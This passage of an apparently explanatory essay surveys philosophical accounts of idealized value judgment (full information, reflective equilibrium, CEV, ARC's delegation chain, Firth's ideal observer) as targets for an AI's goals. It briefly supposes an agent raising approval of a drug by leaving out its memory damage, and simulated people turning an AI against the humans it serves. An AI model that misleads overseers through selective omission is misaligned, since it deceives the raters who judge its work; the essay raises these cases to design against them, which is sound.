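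Sobel also doubts that a judge without human limits would still value things as humans do. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, quotes his claim that the limits full-information theories remove play a fundamental part in shaping people's capacity to value. More memory would help the judge compare lives, but it would also make the judge less likely to value things as humans do.

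Gwern responds by dropping the demand for perfection, since judges under any moral theory can make mistakes. This is reasonable as long as the mistakes are factual ones about what a life would be like, but the target is then no longer a judgment under literally full information. A commenter on the post adds that some pairs of lives may be incomparable. If some of a person's possible informed selves recommend one life and others another, there may be no further fact about which is better.

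A partition can accommodate this disagreement, because it uses the probabilities of verdicts. If 60% of the possible informed selves would accept a state, that state can share a cell with others at 60%. But someone has to weight the informed selves, just as someone had to weight the raters. Choices between anesthetics should cause less difficulty, because few of them require comparing whole ways of life.

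### The same facts in another form

Velleman objects that the result of Brandt's therapy depends on how the person represents the facts. He argues that facts influence desires only through the thoughts, images or sentences that represent them. Any fact has many accurate representations, which can influence people differently, and the facts themselves don't show which one is right. If these premises are true, there may be no single answer to what a person would desire with full information.

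The disease problem supports the second premise, because people's approval of a program depended on whether they read about lives saved or lives lost. Full information would remove any difference in what people learn from the two wordings, but it would not determine whether they should picture the survivors or the dead.

Vividness doesn't settle this either. It would lead Denny to donate, but the more vividly Ernesto imagines cutting off his hand, the less willing he may be to do it. He might decide better if he were given a dry statement of his chances.

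One reply is to give the judge every accurate representation. A judge who sees both wordings of the disease problem knows that they describe the same outcome, and so has to reach a single verdict. But the verdict could still depend on which wording came first, and the wider question of order is part of the topic of reflection. Another reply is to choose representations at random, as is done with survey wordings, though a designer would have to decide which ones to include in the pool.

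The objection matters less when every accurate representation leads to the same verdict. Alfred will probably stop caring about Doggo's happiness whether he reads the robot's wiring diagram or watches someone take it apart. A designer could test for this by varying the presentation, and treat verdicts that change with it as less settled.

### Galaxy Joe

Carlsmith thinks that a judge with full information would be closer to a god than to an ordinary person who has read a great deal. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows the human Joe an ideal world full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. The light is computing something for which the human Joe has no concept. Galaxy Joe says that it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible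 mistake.

The first premise of this objection is that nobody could take in all the facts without becoming a very different kind of mind. That seems right if "all" is taken literally. The second premise is that such a mind would no longer speak for the original person. One might reply that it could do so without being the same person. Carlsmith himself suggests that psychological continuity might be enough, so galaxy Joe has authority because he developed out of Joe.

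But continuity may be too easy to achieve. One could also expand a dog's mind step by step, and Carlsmith doubts that anyone deciding whether to euthanize a dog should consult its galaxy-sized successor. The problem would be simpler if people's values were stored separately from their beliefs. Carlsmith imagines a robot with the goal of maximizing paperclips written in a fixed place in its design. Its programmers could increase its knowledge enormously and then check that the goal hadn't changed. He assumes that humans have no such place to check.

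Rosati argues that the actual person may not care what the informed self wants. In Norlin's account of her example, a person keeps pointing out friends' faults, and the informed self has to empathize with those friends to understand how uncomfortable this makes them. The actual person may lack that empathy and so be unmoved by the informed self's advice. This matters because, as Loeb (1995) argues in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, it is hard to see why people should take an interest in their own good if it has no connection to what motivates them.

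Zhuang makes a similar point about David, who is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know there is a music festival near his apartment. If we predict informed desires from a person's present love of music, we will miss people who have never heard music but would love it. If we predict them from a love of music that David would acquire only through more information, the actual David may feel nothing at the festival, and it is unclear why he should go.

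In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati by counting people's ideals among their motivations. Someone who lacks empathy but wishes to be kinder would then have a reason to listen to the empathetic adviser. The reply does not show that someone without that wish would have a reason to listen.

Shemmer limits the adviser instead. His example is an informed self who has converted to a religion, which the facts permit but don't require. The informed self wants the actual person to convert too, but converting would be unreasonable from the actual person's point of view. Shemmer therefore rules out advice unless someone the person reasonably trusts could see the justification for it. The advice about the genocide passes easily, because a trusted reporter could explain what is wrong with the world that contains it. The advice about Galaxy Joe's machines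 passes only if someone Joe has reason to trust can follow the case for them. Shemmer thinks this limited account is coherent but still falls short of what people ordinarily mean by well-being. The limit looks more useful than continuity as a safeguard against an agent that claims to speak for people's informed selves.

### Which facts are relevant

Murphy suggests that a more modest information requirement might escape the criticisms of Sobel and Rosati. Norlin similarly suggests that "full information" could mean everything a person is capable of knowing. A judge who needs only the relevant facts could remain recognizably human. But Carlsmith asks what determines relevance, and whoever or whatever determines it has control over the result.

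Brandt limits the information to the science of the day, which leaves the scientific community to decide what counts. Loeb considers this kind of limit implausible because a person's good would then depend on when they lived. The limit also works badly for an agent with a new world model, because it can exclude the facts that made a translation necessary. If no scientist has yet discovered that drug B damages memory, the informed rater doesn't learn it either, and a and b stay in the same cell.

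Norlin's suggestion makes relevance depend on the abilities of the person whose good is being judged. Two patients could then care equally about their memories, yet only the one who can follow the pharmacology would reject the drug.

Brandt also has a causal test, under which a fact counts as relevant only if representing it would have a specific effect on the person's desires. Nobody has to say which facts are important, but the test may let in too much. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors and regularly turns altruists into egoists. Any facts in the novel that produce this effect would count as relevant. One could exclude influences that work regardless of their content, such as a pattern of pixels that could convince people of anything, but the novel would still count because it works through its content.

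The causal test is also difficult to apply to one fact at a time. A rater who learns that a certain enzyme breaks down drug B may not change their judgment until they also learn that the patient lacks the enzyme. Twenty facts form more than a million possible combinations, and an agent can't know which of them matter unless it can already predict the rater's response to each. An agent that could do this would already know the informed judgment and have little need for the test.

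In practice, someone will have to select the facts, and the agent is a bad choice. If it told raters that drug B causes less nausea but left out the damage to memory, it could raise the drug's approval without saying anything false. A safer rule would let anyone add a true fact to the description but nobody remove one. The damage to memory would then come up as soon as one participant knew about it. However, the raters would tire long before they had read every fact, and some facts in the new model might have no description they could understand.

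## Judgments after reflection

A judge who knows every fact about a fine state still has to take the facts in some order and decide what to do when they pull in different directions. A designer who wants the judgment that results from this thinking has to specify a procedure. It starts from a person's present state of mind, s₀, which includes their beliefs, principles and particular judgments. The allowed steps are the changes that may turn one state of mind into the next, such as hearing an argument or comparing two cases. A stopping rule determines when the verdict is final. If the procedure stops after n steps, the target is

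P(y, given x) = P(y, given a full account of x, and sₙ)

Stopping the reflection after a hundred years always yields an answer, but it may come before the judge has finished thinking. Letting the reflection continue until no further step would change any verdict avoids this problem, though the judge may never reach that point.

The allowed steps are also hard to list. Hearing arguments would clearly be allowed and being hit on the head would not, but many influences lie in between. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith imagines a machine that produces bliss, with reward signals so strong that people who spend time in it come to see that time as the highest good. He supposes that these signals are the same in kind as those produced by travel or good food. A designer who lets the judge travel would therefore need a reason to keep the judge out of the machine.

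### Rawls's reflective equilibrium

John Rawls described the best-known procedure of this sort in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The procedure starts from considered judgments, which are those a person makes confidently, while calm, and with nothing to gain from the answer. The person looks for general principles that account for these judgments. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, the person may revise either one, and continues until the principles and judgments fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. In the wide version, the person also considers rival principles and the arguments for them.

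Giovanni, from Carlsmith's list, is not in equilibrium, because he judges the cases of the distant child and the drowning child differently but sees no relevant difference between the two acts. If he changes either judgment to match the other, states that differ only in which act he performed share a cell. If he instead decides that there is a relevant difference, those states get separate cells.

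Rawls's procedure permits all three outcomes. He left open whether there is only one equilibrium and whether people could reach it, and he expected that new cases might upset any equilibrium they did reach. Someone using the procedure to improve their own views can make the choices it leaves open as they go, so this is not a serious defect for them. But an agent that has to predict the outcome needs a rule for which conflict the person addresses first and which side of it they revise.

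Carlsmith mentions that some philosophers think the equilibrium determines what is valuable, rather than merely indicating it. On that view, if Giovanni has three possible equilibria, he has three possible sets of values, and there is no further fact about which equilibrium he ought to reach.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI work out the volition of all of humanity and then act on it. He illustrates volition with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it contains one, when the diamond is actually in box B. Although Fred has decided on box A, Yudkowsky says that his volition is for box B. He uses the term "dynamic" for the process that works out a person's volition from knowledge about them.

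Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. Knowing more corrects mistakes like Fred's about the boxes. Thinking faster means having extra time and intelligence, which might help someone find a simpler way to get what they want.

If we were more the people we wished we were, we would lose the motives we reject in ourselves. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and with less hatred he would be horrified by his decision. The dynamic therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. To account for people growing up together, the dynamic also models how they influence one another, because nobody develops in isolation.

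The rest of the definition deals with disagreement and uncertainty, which Yudkowsky describes with three quantities. Spread is high when the extrapolation could end in several different ways. Muddle is inconsistency, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. A strong, consistent preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, because Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority vote. He also wanted the AI to require much more agreement to act on humanity's behalf than to refrain from acting. But he was still revising these rules when he published the essay, and he had already moved them out of the starting design.

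If spread and muddle are too high, the AI leaves the question pending and calls a programmer, or shuts itself down. If the extrapolation succeeds, people might prefer a different dynamic, which would then replace the original, so the result need not be a verdict on states of the world. Yudkowsky admits that somebody has to write the original dynamic, and that different satisfactory starting definitions may lead to different final ones. They may also converge, but he gives no argument that they will.

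He also does not specify how to measure the strength of a wish, how far to extrapolate it, or how much weight to give distance. *CEV*, an online essay on the tension between coherence and extrapolation, argues that agreement gets harder to find the more one extrapolates, because people's ideals for themselves differ more than their everyday wishes. It therefore recommends finding the shared volition before extrapolating it.

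For example, suppose two people both reject surgery without an anesthetic, but after long reflection one of them would come to think that pain builds character. If the dynamic extrapolates their wishes first, it finds no agreement about such surgery. If it combines their wishes first, it starts from a shared rejection, and it is unclear whose reflection should then be able to overturn that rejection.

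### One person with unlimited time

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) describes a process for finding an AI's goals that could be written down as mathematics. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying such a process instead of the goals themselves. Christiano's process uses a mathematical model of one person's brain, H, and an idealized computer with unlimited memory and speed, T. H is defined as the result of a brute-force search for a model that explains a set of brain scans. In a simulated setting with access to T, H thinks and computes for as long as it takes, then produces an output, U, which the AI tries to maximize.

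The simplest version of U is a utility function that H has worked out. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the LessWrong discussion of the proposal, Christiano says that his own version produces only a number. H may use the computer to simulate the AI, see what it does, and choose the number accordingly, as a kind of reward. The AI only has to reason about what the result would probably be, without running any of this, as people can reason about a calculation too long to complete.

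One commenter compared H to a kidnapped person who must spend life in a box answering a moral question, and who might become mentally ill or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that H could begin by creating pleasant surroundings and a community of colleagues, including copies of H and simulations of other people. But he pointed out that H's values might still change, because anyone who had an infinitely powerful computer would realize that their situation was hypothetical, and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

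That could have serious consequences for everyone outside the simulation. Another participant in the discussion asked what would happen if people's real values were largely selfish. The simulated people would presumably discover this and make the AI serve them instead of the biological humans it was built for. A third worried that H's early decisions about the environment would influence later ones, which might make the outcome chaotic.

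The definition is precise only once someone specifies H and T in detail. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the proposal, gives hunger as an example. One reason to leave it out of the model is that hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, but the capacity to be hungry is also part of what lets people sympathize with others who suffer. How long the simulation should run is similarly unclear. Even with ample time, reflection might stop at a local optimum, a view that looks better than every similar view but is worse than a very different one that H never considers.

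Christiano claimed only that, as far as he knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not recommend building an AI with it. The goal was useful because it was exact enough for people to raise concrete objections.

### Delegating to tomorrow's self

Nine years later, Christiano helped write a different definition. It appears in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report he wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The report is mainly about how to get an AI to answer questions truthfully about things that it knows and people can understand. The appendix explains how such answers might be enough to define a goal that covers the distant future, including things that nobody understands today.

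The procedure starts with an actual person today. The AI considers many possible worlds, and most of them contain people this person could hand the decision to, usually versions of themselves from the next day. The person asks the AI what happened to these candidates and picks the one they trust most. If tomorrow's self gets dinner in one world and misses a meal in another, the person would lean toward the one who ate. The person only has to judge events over the next 24 hours or so.

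The chosen delegate, H₁, then picks H₂ in the same way, and so on. After many rounds, the last delegate has learned enough to have opinions about the far future, and the AI rates today's actions by how much that delegate would like them. The AI predicts every choice after the first. A delegate may also hand over to another person or a machine that they think would decide more wisely.

When someone asked Christiano why he had changed his definition, he said his basic concern was whether an AI capable of acquiring power could reason about the abstract 2012 definition. The newer definition relies on predictions about people and the future that such an AI should find easy or would need to make anyway. His smaller concern was that the hypothetical people in the old definition were very unlike real people and might reach bad, or at least different, conclusions. The delegates in the new definition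 live in the real world, where an AI protects them. Ideally, they couldn't tell that they were part of a definition, which would prevent the change of mind that Christiano had expected in H.

The newer version also changes when people reflect. *How is ARC planning to use ELK* describes the hope that an AI will give people the time and safety to work out what they want, and keep their options open in the meantime. People would decide for themselves when and how AI takes part in their reflection. The AI would need to know very little about the final delegate's values beyond the fact that the delegate won't want to be dead or powerless.

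ARC did not intend the definition to be complete. The only stopping rule is to run the process for a long time. Because the future is uncertain, a person has to choose between probability distributions over delegates, and ARC leaves open how to combine the opinions of the delegates in a distribution. Christiano also concedes that a delegate who discovers that the AI made a mistake long ago might keep quiet, because they would not exist if the AI had acted differently.

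Small errors can also add up over a long chain. One handover a day for ten years makes about 3,650 handovers. If each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of going irreparably wrong, the whole chain would succeed less than 3% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, it would succeed about 96% of the time. *Eliciting latent knowledge* treats this risk as essentially inevitable, because people already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow. They do, but they don't normally treat the opinions they will hold in ten years as settling what they should do today.

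### The same arguments in another order

A procedure is path-dependent if the same person can end up with different values by meeting the same facts and arguments in a different order. Yudkowsky expected this of Fred, a hunter-gatherer in one version of the story who has never heard of AI. He thought that if Fred spent years learning enough to design an AI, different possible versions of Fred would probably produce different designs.

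Suppose a judge reads two true accounts of surgery. One describes a patient who is in agony on the operating table but will remember nothing. The other describes a patient who felt nothing during surgery but is terrified the next morning by a false memory of pain. The judge forms a principle from whichever account comes first, and will give it up only if a later account contradicts it.

The judge ends up with the same information in either order but reaches different conclusions. If the account of the operation comes first, the judge concludes that an operation is unacceptable when the patient feels pain during it, and then treats the false memory as a matter for aftercare. If the account of the morning after comes first, the judge concludes that what matters is what the patient has to live with, and then dismisses the forgotten agony because it is over.

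| Fine state | Operating table first | Morning after first | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt pain and remembers it | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | 0 |
| Felt pain and remembers nothing | Unacceptable | Acceptable | 0.5 |
| Felt nothing but remembers pain | Acceptable | Unacceptable | 0.5 |
| Felt nothing and remembers nothing | Acceptable | Acceptable | 1 |

The first order divides the states by what the patient felt, and the second by what the patient remembers. Neither partition refines the other, and their common refinement separates all four states.

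The order might no longer matter if a different rule for the steps required the judge to reread both accounts and look for a principle that fits them together. The judge in the example never does this, because neither account strictly contradicts the principle the judge formed from the other.

ARC suggests averaging over paths, mainly as a defense against manipulation. In its example, somebody who wants more paperclips shows a person a carefully chosen ten-second ad. Five years later, the person decides to devote their life to making paperclips, and nothing in their thinking along the way looks suspicious. But the person could have seen many other ads, and beforehand they wouldn't have cared which. Almost all of their possible selves who saw a different ad think a future full of paperclips would be bad. If 1 of 100 equally trusted selves accepts that future, the average acceptance is 1%,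 so the ad has very little effect.

Averaging works well when nearly all the paths agree and one is an outlier. But in the surgery example the paths are evenly divided, so averaging gives forgotten pain and false memories of pain the same verdict, even though they get different verdicts in either order of reading. Recording each path's verdict separately would prevent this, as it would with raters who disagree.

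Yudkowsky's scheme would count the disagreement as spread and leave the two middle states unranked. An agent following it could still avoid pain that the patient will remember, and prefer operations with neither pain nor false memories. It would have no guidance for choosing between a drug that risks forgotten pain and one that risks false memories, but it wouldn't mistake an effect of reading order for one of the judge's values.

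### What experiments on reflection have found

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found a similar effect in professional philosophers. They gave the philosophers and two comparison groups hypothetical cases to judge. The cases concerned the difference between acting and failing to act, whether luck affects how much blame someone deserves, and the doctrine of the double effect, which treats harm used as a means as worse than harm that is only a side effect. The order of the cases influenced the judgments of all the groups to a similar degree. It also substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so an arbitrary ordering could affect how they would judge new cases.

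Schwitzgebel and Cushman's later study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), tested whether reflection would reduce framing and order effects. It used a version of the disease problem and trolley problems, in which a person can sacrifice someone to save others from a runaway trolley. Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to spend the time thinking of variants of the case and other ways of describing it. This is close to what a designer would recommend against framing effects, yet it reduced neither effect. The effects were no smaller among participants who said they had held a stable opinion on the issue before the experiment. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed that order affects moral philosophers too.

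These results suggest that a short pause and a reminder to think will not remove path dependence. They are weaker evidence about longer reflection, because the participants thought alone, in the middle of a questionnaire, and nobody told them that their answers depended on the order.

Deliberative polls, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, give people more time and other people to talk to. A random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses them in moderated small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. In 2019, America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters together for a long weekend to discuss five national issues. Fishkin and colleagues (2021) compared them with a control group that only answered the questions, and found that the deliberators' policy views had become much less polarized. In a follow-up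 about a year later, the deliberators also differed from the control group in how they voted. This is evidence of a lasting effect, though a vote does not show whether someone has kept a particular policy opinion.

In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) used a language model as a mediator. Participants wrote their opinions on a political question, and the model drafted statements that a small group might agree on. The participants then criticized the drafts, and the model revised them. The experiments had 5,734 participants in total. In a direct comparison, people preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Group members' views often moved closer together.

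Agreement of this kind does not rule out path dependence. Two groups with the same initial opinions could converge on different statements, especially if the mediator put different arguments first. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign similar groups to different orders of the same material and compare the statements they reach.

People may also return toward their earlier opinions after a conversation ends. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month after a chatbot had argued with them about a political issue. Roughly two-fifths of the initial change in opinion remained. A chatbot trying to persuade someone is a poor model of balanced deliberation, but the result shows why a designer should not treat an opinion recorded at the end of a discussion as the person's final view.

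An experiment lasting a few days could still provide evidence about the limit if it measured how fast the effect of order shrinks. Suppose two groups hear the same arguments in opposite orders, and the shares who accept some state differ by 20 percentage points at first and by 15 after a day of discussion. The gap might be shrinking by a quarter each day, in which case it will eventually disappear, or it might be moving halfway toward a permanent gap of 10 points each day. On the second day, the gap would be 11.25 points in the first case and 12.5 in the second, a difference too small to detect with 500 people in each group. After ten days, the gaps would be about 1 point and 10 points, and the same experiment could distinguish them.

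Even if the gap were zero after ten days, that result would apply only to people who remained much as they were. Rawls's procedure requires little more than that, and ARC's chain begins with such people, so the experiment would bear directly on the chain's early links. It would tell us far less about H after centuries with an unlimited computer, or about a humanity that had become more intelligent and changed its own motives, because those changes could create disagreements that present-day people would never reach.

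## The judgments of an ideal observer

The result of reflection can depend on whose attitudes it starts from and on the path it takes. A designer could avoid this by having the agent predict how an ideal observer, defined only by a list of traits, would react to each fine state.

The best-known list is in Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1951). Firth offered it as an account of what ethical statements mean, in which calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. He called the account absolutist because, as Campbell (2018) explains in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, it contains no essential terms whose meaning changes with the speaker. If one person calls an operation right and another calls it wrong, they contradict each other because both are talking about the same kind of observer. *Absolutist-Dispositional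 Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory on this ground. If the two people were only reporting what their own informed selves would want, both could be correct.

David Hume and Adam Smith had described similar judges in the eighteenth century. Hume noticed that sympathy weakens with distance, and thought people correct for this by adopting a shared general point of view. Smith advised people whose interests conflict with someone else's to look at both sets of interests "with the eyes of a third person". His impartial spectator is much closer to ordinary people than Firth's observer is. Ben-Moshe explains in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that people imagine this spectator by drawing on their experience of judging and being judged, once they realize that actual bystanders may be ill-informed or have a stake in the matter.

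### Firth's conditions

Kawall (2013) says in *Ideal Observer Theories* that theorists try to give the ideal observer traits that would eliminate common flaws in people's moral reactions, such as false beliefs and bias in their own favor. Firth's observer is omniscient, omnipercipient, disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal human being.

Firth's omniscient observer knows every non-ethical fact. Firth leaves out ethical facts because a definition of "right" can't rely on a judge who already knows which acts are right. He also can't limit the observer to the relevant facts without defining relevance, and the obvious definition, that relevant facts are those that ought to affect the verdict, uses an ethical term. Requiring knowledge of all non-ethical facts avoids the need to define relevance. Brandt later proposed a definition of relevance that he thought was not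 circular, which would allow the observer to know less.

An omnipercipient observer also imagines all these facts vividly. Firth points out that people sometimes disqualify themselves as judges because they can't picture some of the facts well enough. He mentions the suggestion that people treat strangers worse than brothers partly because they imagine strangers' joys and sorrows less vividly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) quotes Firth's definition of a disinterested observer as one "entirely lacking in particular interests". Such an observer could want every injured child to recover, but could not want Ana to recover because she is Ana. John Stuart Mill had defined impartiality as being influenced only by the considerations that ought to influence the case, which is circular if the impartial judge is supposed to tell us what those considerations are. Firth's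 definition avoids the circularity because it mentions only what the judge wants.

A dispassionate observer feels no emotions, and a consistent one always reacts to the same act in the same way. These traits, like the others, are psychological, so one could in principle find out whether somebody had them without first answering an ethical question. This is why Firth thought he could state the theory without ethical terms. Whether choosing the traits already requires values is a separate question that arises for every kind of idealization.

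### A mother and two injured children

Suppose two children, Ana and Ben, have fallen on a mountain path. They are in equal pain and both will recover. One of their mothers has a car with room for one child, so the other child has to wait for an ambulance. The two families are alike in every other way.

The table compares the verdicts of Ana's mother, after full information and reflection, with those of two possible ideal observers. It assumes that, after reflection, she still cares most about which child gets the ride.

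| Fine state | Ana's mother, idealized | Observer who values parental loyalty | Observer who considers only the children's pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's mother drives Ana | Favors | Favors | Favors |
| Ana's mother drives Ben | Opposes | Opposes | Favors |
| Ben's mother drives Ben | Opposes | Favors | Favors |
| Ben's mother drives Ana | Favors | Opposes | Favors |

With full information, Ana's mother would know how frightened Ben is, and reflection might make her care more about him. But the procedure starts from her love for Ana and doesn't require her to give it up, so her verdicts depend on which child gets the ride. An ideal observer has no such starting point and can't favor a state because it is better for Ana in particular.

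The observer can still approve of a mother who puts her own child first, a point Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, credits to Cynthia Stark. An impartial judge may think that parents should give their own children special care, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most people would find a parent who did otherwise highly eccentric, if not monstrous. But the observer can't approve of such special care from Ana's mother and condemn it from Ben's.

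A designer whose agent affects both families has a reason to prefer the observer, because the idealized mothers would give opposite verdicts on every state in the table and someone would have to decide how much weight each gets. However, Ana's mother can recognize her informed self's advice as growing out of her own concerns, and she has no such connection to the observer. Ben-Moshe objects that Firth idealizes the observer so much that it becomes unclear why its decisions should bind or motivate anyone.

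### Merging and splitting states

Firth was analyzing ethical language. Reading the traits he gave the ideal observer as instructions to merge or split fine states in a world model is a new use, and neither he nor his critics are responsible for it.

The earlier formulas added up verdicts over raters and occasions. An ideal observer is a single rater whose consistent verdicts don't vary by occasion. The target is then a function R that assigns one verdict to each fine state. Yes-or-no verdicts divide the fine states into at most two cells, and graded verdicts can divide them into more.

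Disinterest merges states that differ only in who occupies which position. If π is a complete exchange of two or more individuals, then

R(x) = R(πx)

for every fine state x. In the mountain example, exchanging Ana's family with Ben's turns "Ana's mother drives Ana" into "Ben's mother drives Ben", so these two states must share a cell. They do in both observers' columns, but not in the mother's.

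A complete exchange has to include people's relationships, fears and needs. Suppose one patient dreads being awake during surgery and another dreads losing consciousness. Whether both get what they want or both get what they dread, one patient is awake and the other is unconscious. But a complete exchange can't turn one outcome into the other, because each patient's fear moves along with the treatment. A disinterested observer can therefore still tell the two outcomes apart.

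Disinterest therefore also permits general prejudices. An observer could regard a beating as worse when the victim is free than when the victim is enslaved. If the two victims exchanged everything, including their status, the observer would still judge the free person's beating to be worse, and the verdict would be equally unfair. Ben-Moshe finds a similar gap in Smith's theory. A spectator shaped by a slaveholding society might judge fairly between slaveholders while not counting slaves as people at all. Ben-Moshe argues for a second stage that demands more than the absence of particular interests, in which a universal spectator considers the interests and perspectives of everyone affected.

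A consistent observer gives the same verdict on a state however it is described, as in the two wordings of the disease problem, because the observer reacts to the state itself. Consistency doesn't determine what that verdict is or require similar verdicts on similar cases.

An ideal observer can use its knowledge to put states that look alike into different cells, just as human raters can when they have full information. The observer also knows details such as the color of the surgeon's socks, but a detail like this creates a new cell only if it changes the observer's reaction.

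Vivid imagination can cause a known difference to affect the observer's verdict. It should also reduce the influence of whichever fact someone presents most vividly. For example, an observer judging Ernesto's situation under the boulder would picture his death as clearly as the loss of his hand. The observer could also picture the suffering of animals this clearly. Taliaferro (1988), in *The Environmental Ethics of the Ideal Observer*, argues that ideal observer theory is not centered on humans.

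If the judge is dispassionate, states that differ only in how they would stir a judge's feelings share a cell, such as two equally painful injuries where one looks more disgusting. The patient's own feelings still count as facts, so a state in which the patient is terrified can have a separate cell.

### Observers who disagree

Brandt was sympathetic to Firth's theory. In 1955, he listed several of its merits, including that it explains why people value advice from those who are knowledgeable, impartial and consistent. But he argued that two observers could meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently to the same act.

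The argument relies on the difference between knowing a fact and reacting to it. Firth's conditions determine what the observers know and exclude certain influences on them, but they leave some dispositions open, and people acquire different dispositions from their upbringing. Both observers in the mountain example know that Ana's mother loves Ana, and neither has any interest in Ana as such. But one thinks that a mother should put her own child first, and the other gives this no weight.

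If such observers are possible, Firth's definition can leave an act neither right nor wrong. He says that an act is right if every ideal observer would react in the appropriate way, so calling it right is false when some of them would not, and by the same rule calling it wrong may also be false. Two people arguing about the act would still contradict each other, but both might be mistaken.

One response is to accept the gaps. Ben-Moshe cites Thomas Carson's suggestion that observers might agree about some moral issues and not others, which would put the theory between objectivism and extreme relativism. An agent could then act on the unanimous verdicts and treat the other states as unsettled. In the mountain example, both observers favor a mother who drives her own child but disagree about one who drives the other child, so the agent would treat only the second case as unsettled.

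This can work if most of the important verdicts are unanimous. However, grouping all disputed states together would merge a state that only the first observer favors with one that only the second favors. To keep them apart, the target would need to record each observer's verdict separately, as it would with human raters. A designer could instead use the share of observers who approve, but would then have to weight the possible observers, as with a person's possible informed selves.

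Brandt himself responded by defending a relativist version of the theory. This version accounts for the disagreement but gives up the single standard Firth wanted. It also makes the target less useful to an agent acting for people whose standards differ, because someone has to decide whose standard applies.

Another response relies on the requirement that the observer be otherwise normal. If all normal people shared the remaining dispositions, the observers would agree. But "normal" is vague. If it means statistically typical, the verdict depends on the population and the period, and a typical member of a slaveholding society may see nothing wrong with slavery. If it means psychologically healthy, someone has to decide what counts as healthy and which healthy reactions to include.

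*Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* develops the second idea in two steps. First, psychologically healthy people's views about which traits are ideal identify a class of semi-ideal observers. Then the semi-ideal observers' views identify the traits of the ideal observers. This gives the ideal observer a much fuller character than Firth's list does, but that character depends on what actual people admire. If healthy people from different cultures admire different traits, the resulting ideal observers may disagree too.

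Campbell replaces "normal" with "minimal", meaning that the observer has the simplest psychology that can support the listed traits. This is more precise, and it prevents a theorist from adding convenient dispositions by calling them normal. But it works only if the listed traits are enough to produce a reaction. A minimal observer with Firth's five traits might know and imagine everything without preferring any state to any other.

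### Whether a judge without passions would care

In his 1979 book, Brandt doubted that a purely disinterested being would support a moral system at all. If the observer is indifferent to everything, R assigns the same verdict to every fine state, which puts them all in one cell. An agent could then predict this target perfectly without learning anything from it.

Firth has a partial answer, because a disinterested observer lacks only *particular* interests and could still want people in general not to suffer. But the only source for this wish on Firth's list is the observer's otherwise normal psychology. The observer would also have to hold the wish without any feeling, since Firth excludes emotions.

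Critics also doubt that such a judge could understand what is at stake. Iris Marion Young, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, argues that people have no motive to make moral judgments unless they have a passionate interest in the outcome. She also denies that one person can fully empathize with another in a different social position. Firth could reply that his observer has unlimited imagination by definition. But if imagining terror vividly requires some capacity to feel it, the observer could not be both omnipercipient and dispassionate, as Firth requires.

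Jonathan Harrison, who raised fourteen concerns about Firth's theory in 1956, suggested that the theory should concern ideal reactions instead of ideal observers. This might remove the conflict, because someone who has felt terror could remember it while judging calmly. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, adopts Harrison's focus on reactions but argues that they must come from a passionate being. She thinks this would provide a motive for action and keep ethical decisions within human grasp.

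Readmitting every emotion would bring back the biases that Firth wanted to remove. It would be better to exclude only emotions directed at particular people as such. The observer could then feel distress at anyone's pain but could not hold a grudge against one surgeon. The verdict would still be the same if individuals completely traded places, and the observer would have a reason to care what happens in the operating room.

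### Adding compassion

Firth considered adding compassion to the observer's list of traits, which is the obvious step if the observer needs to care about people. As Campbell quotes him, he thought this was unnecessary, though not a logical mistake. In his view, compassion helps a judge mainly because it is closely connected to knowledge and disinterestedness, which his observer already has.

Griffin (1980) makes the stronger claim that an omniscient perceiver would necessarily be an impartial sympathizer. The claim depends on a particular understanding of perception. Smith's theory offers some support, because his spectator sympathizes by imagining what another person feels. As Campbell notes, Smith therefore doesn't need to define the spectator as benevolent. But a cruel person can vividly imagine a victim's pain and enjoy it, so imagination alone doesn't seem to guarantee concern. Smith's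 spectator also feels something on the other person's behalf, which Firth's strict condition on emotions rules out.

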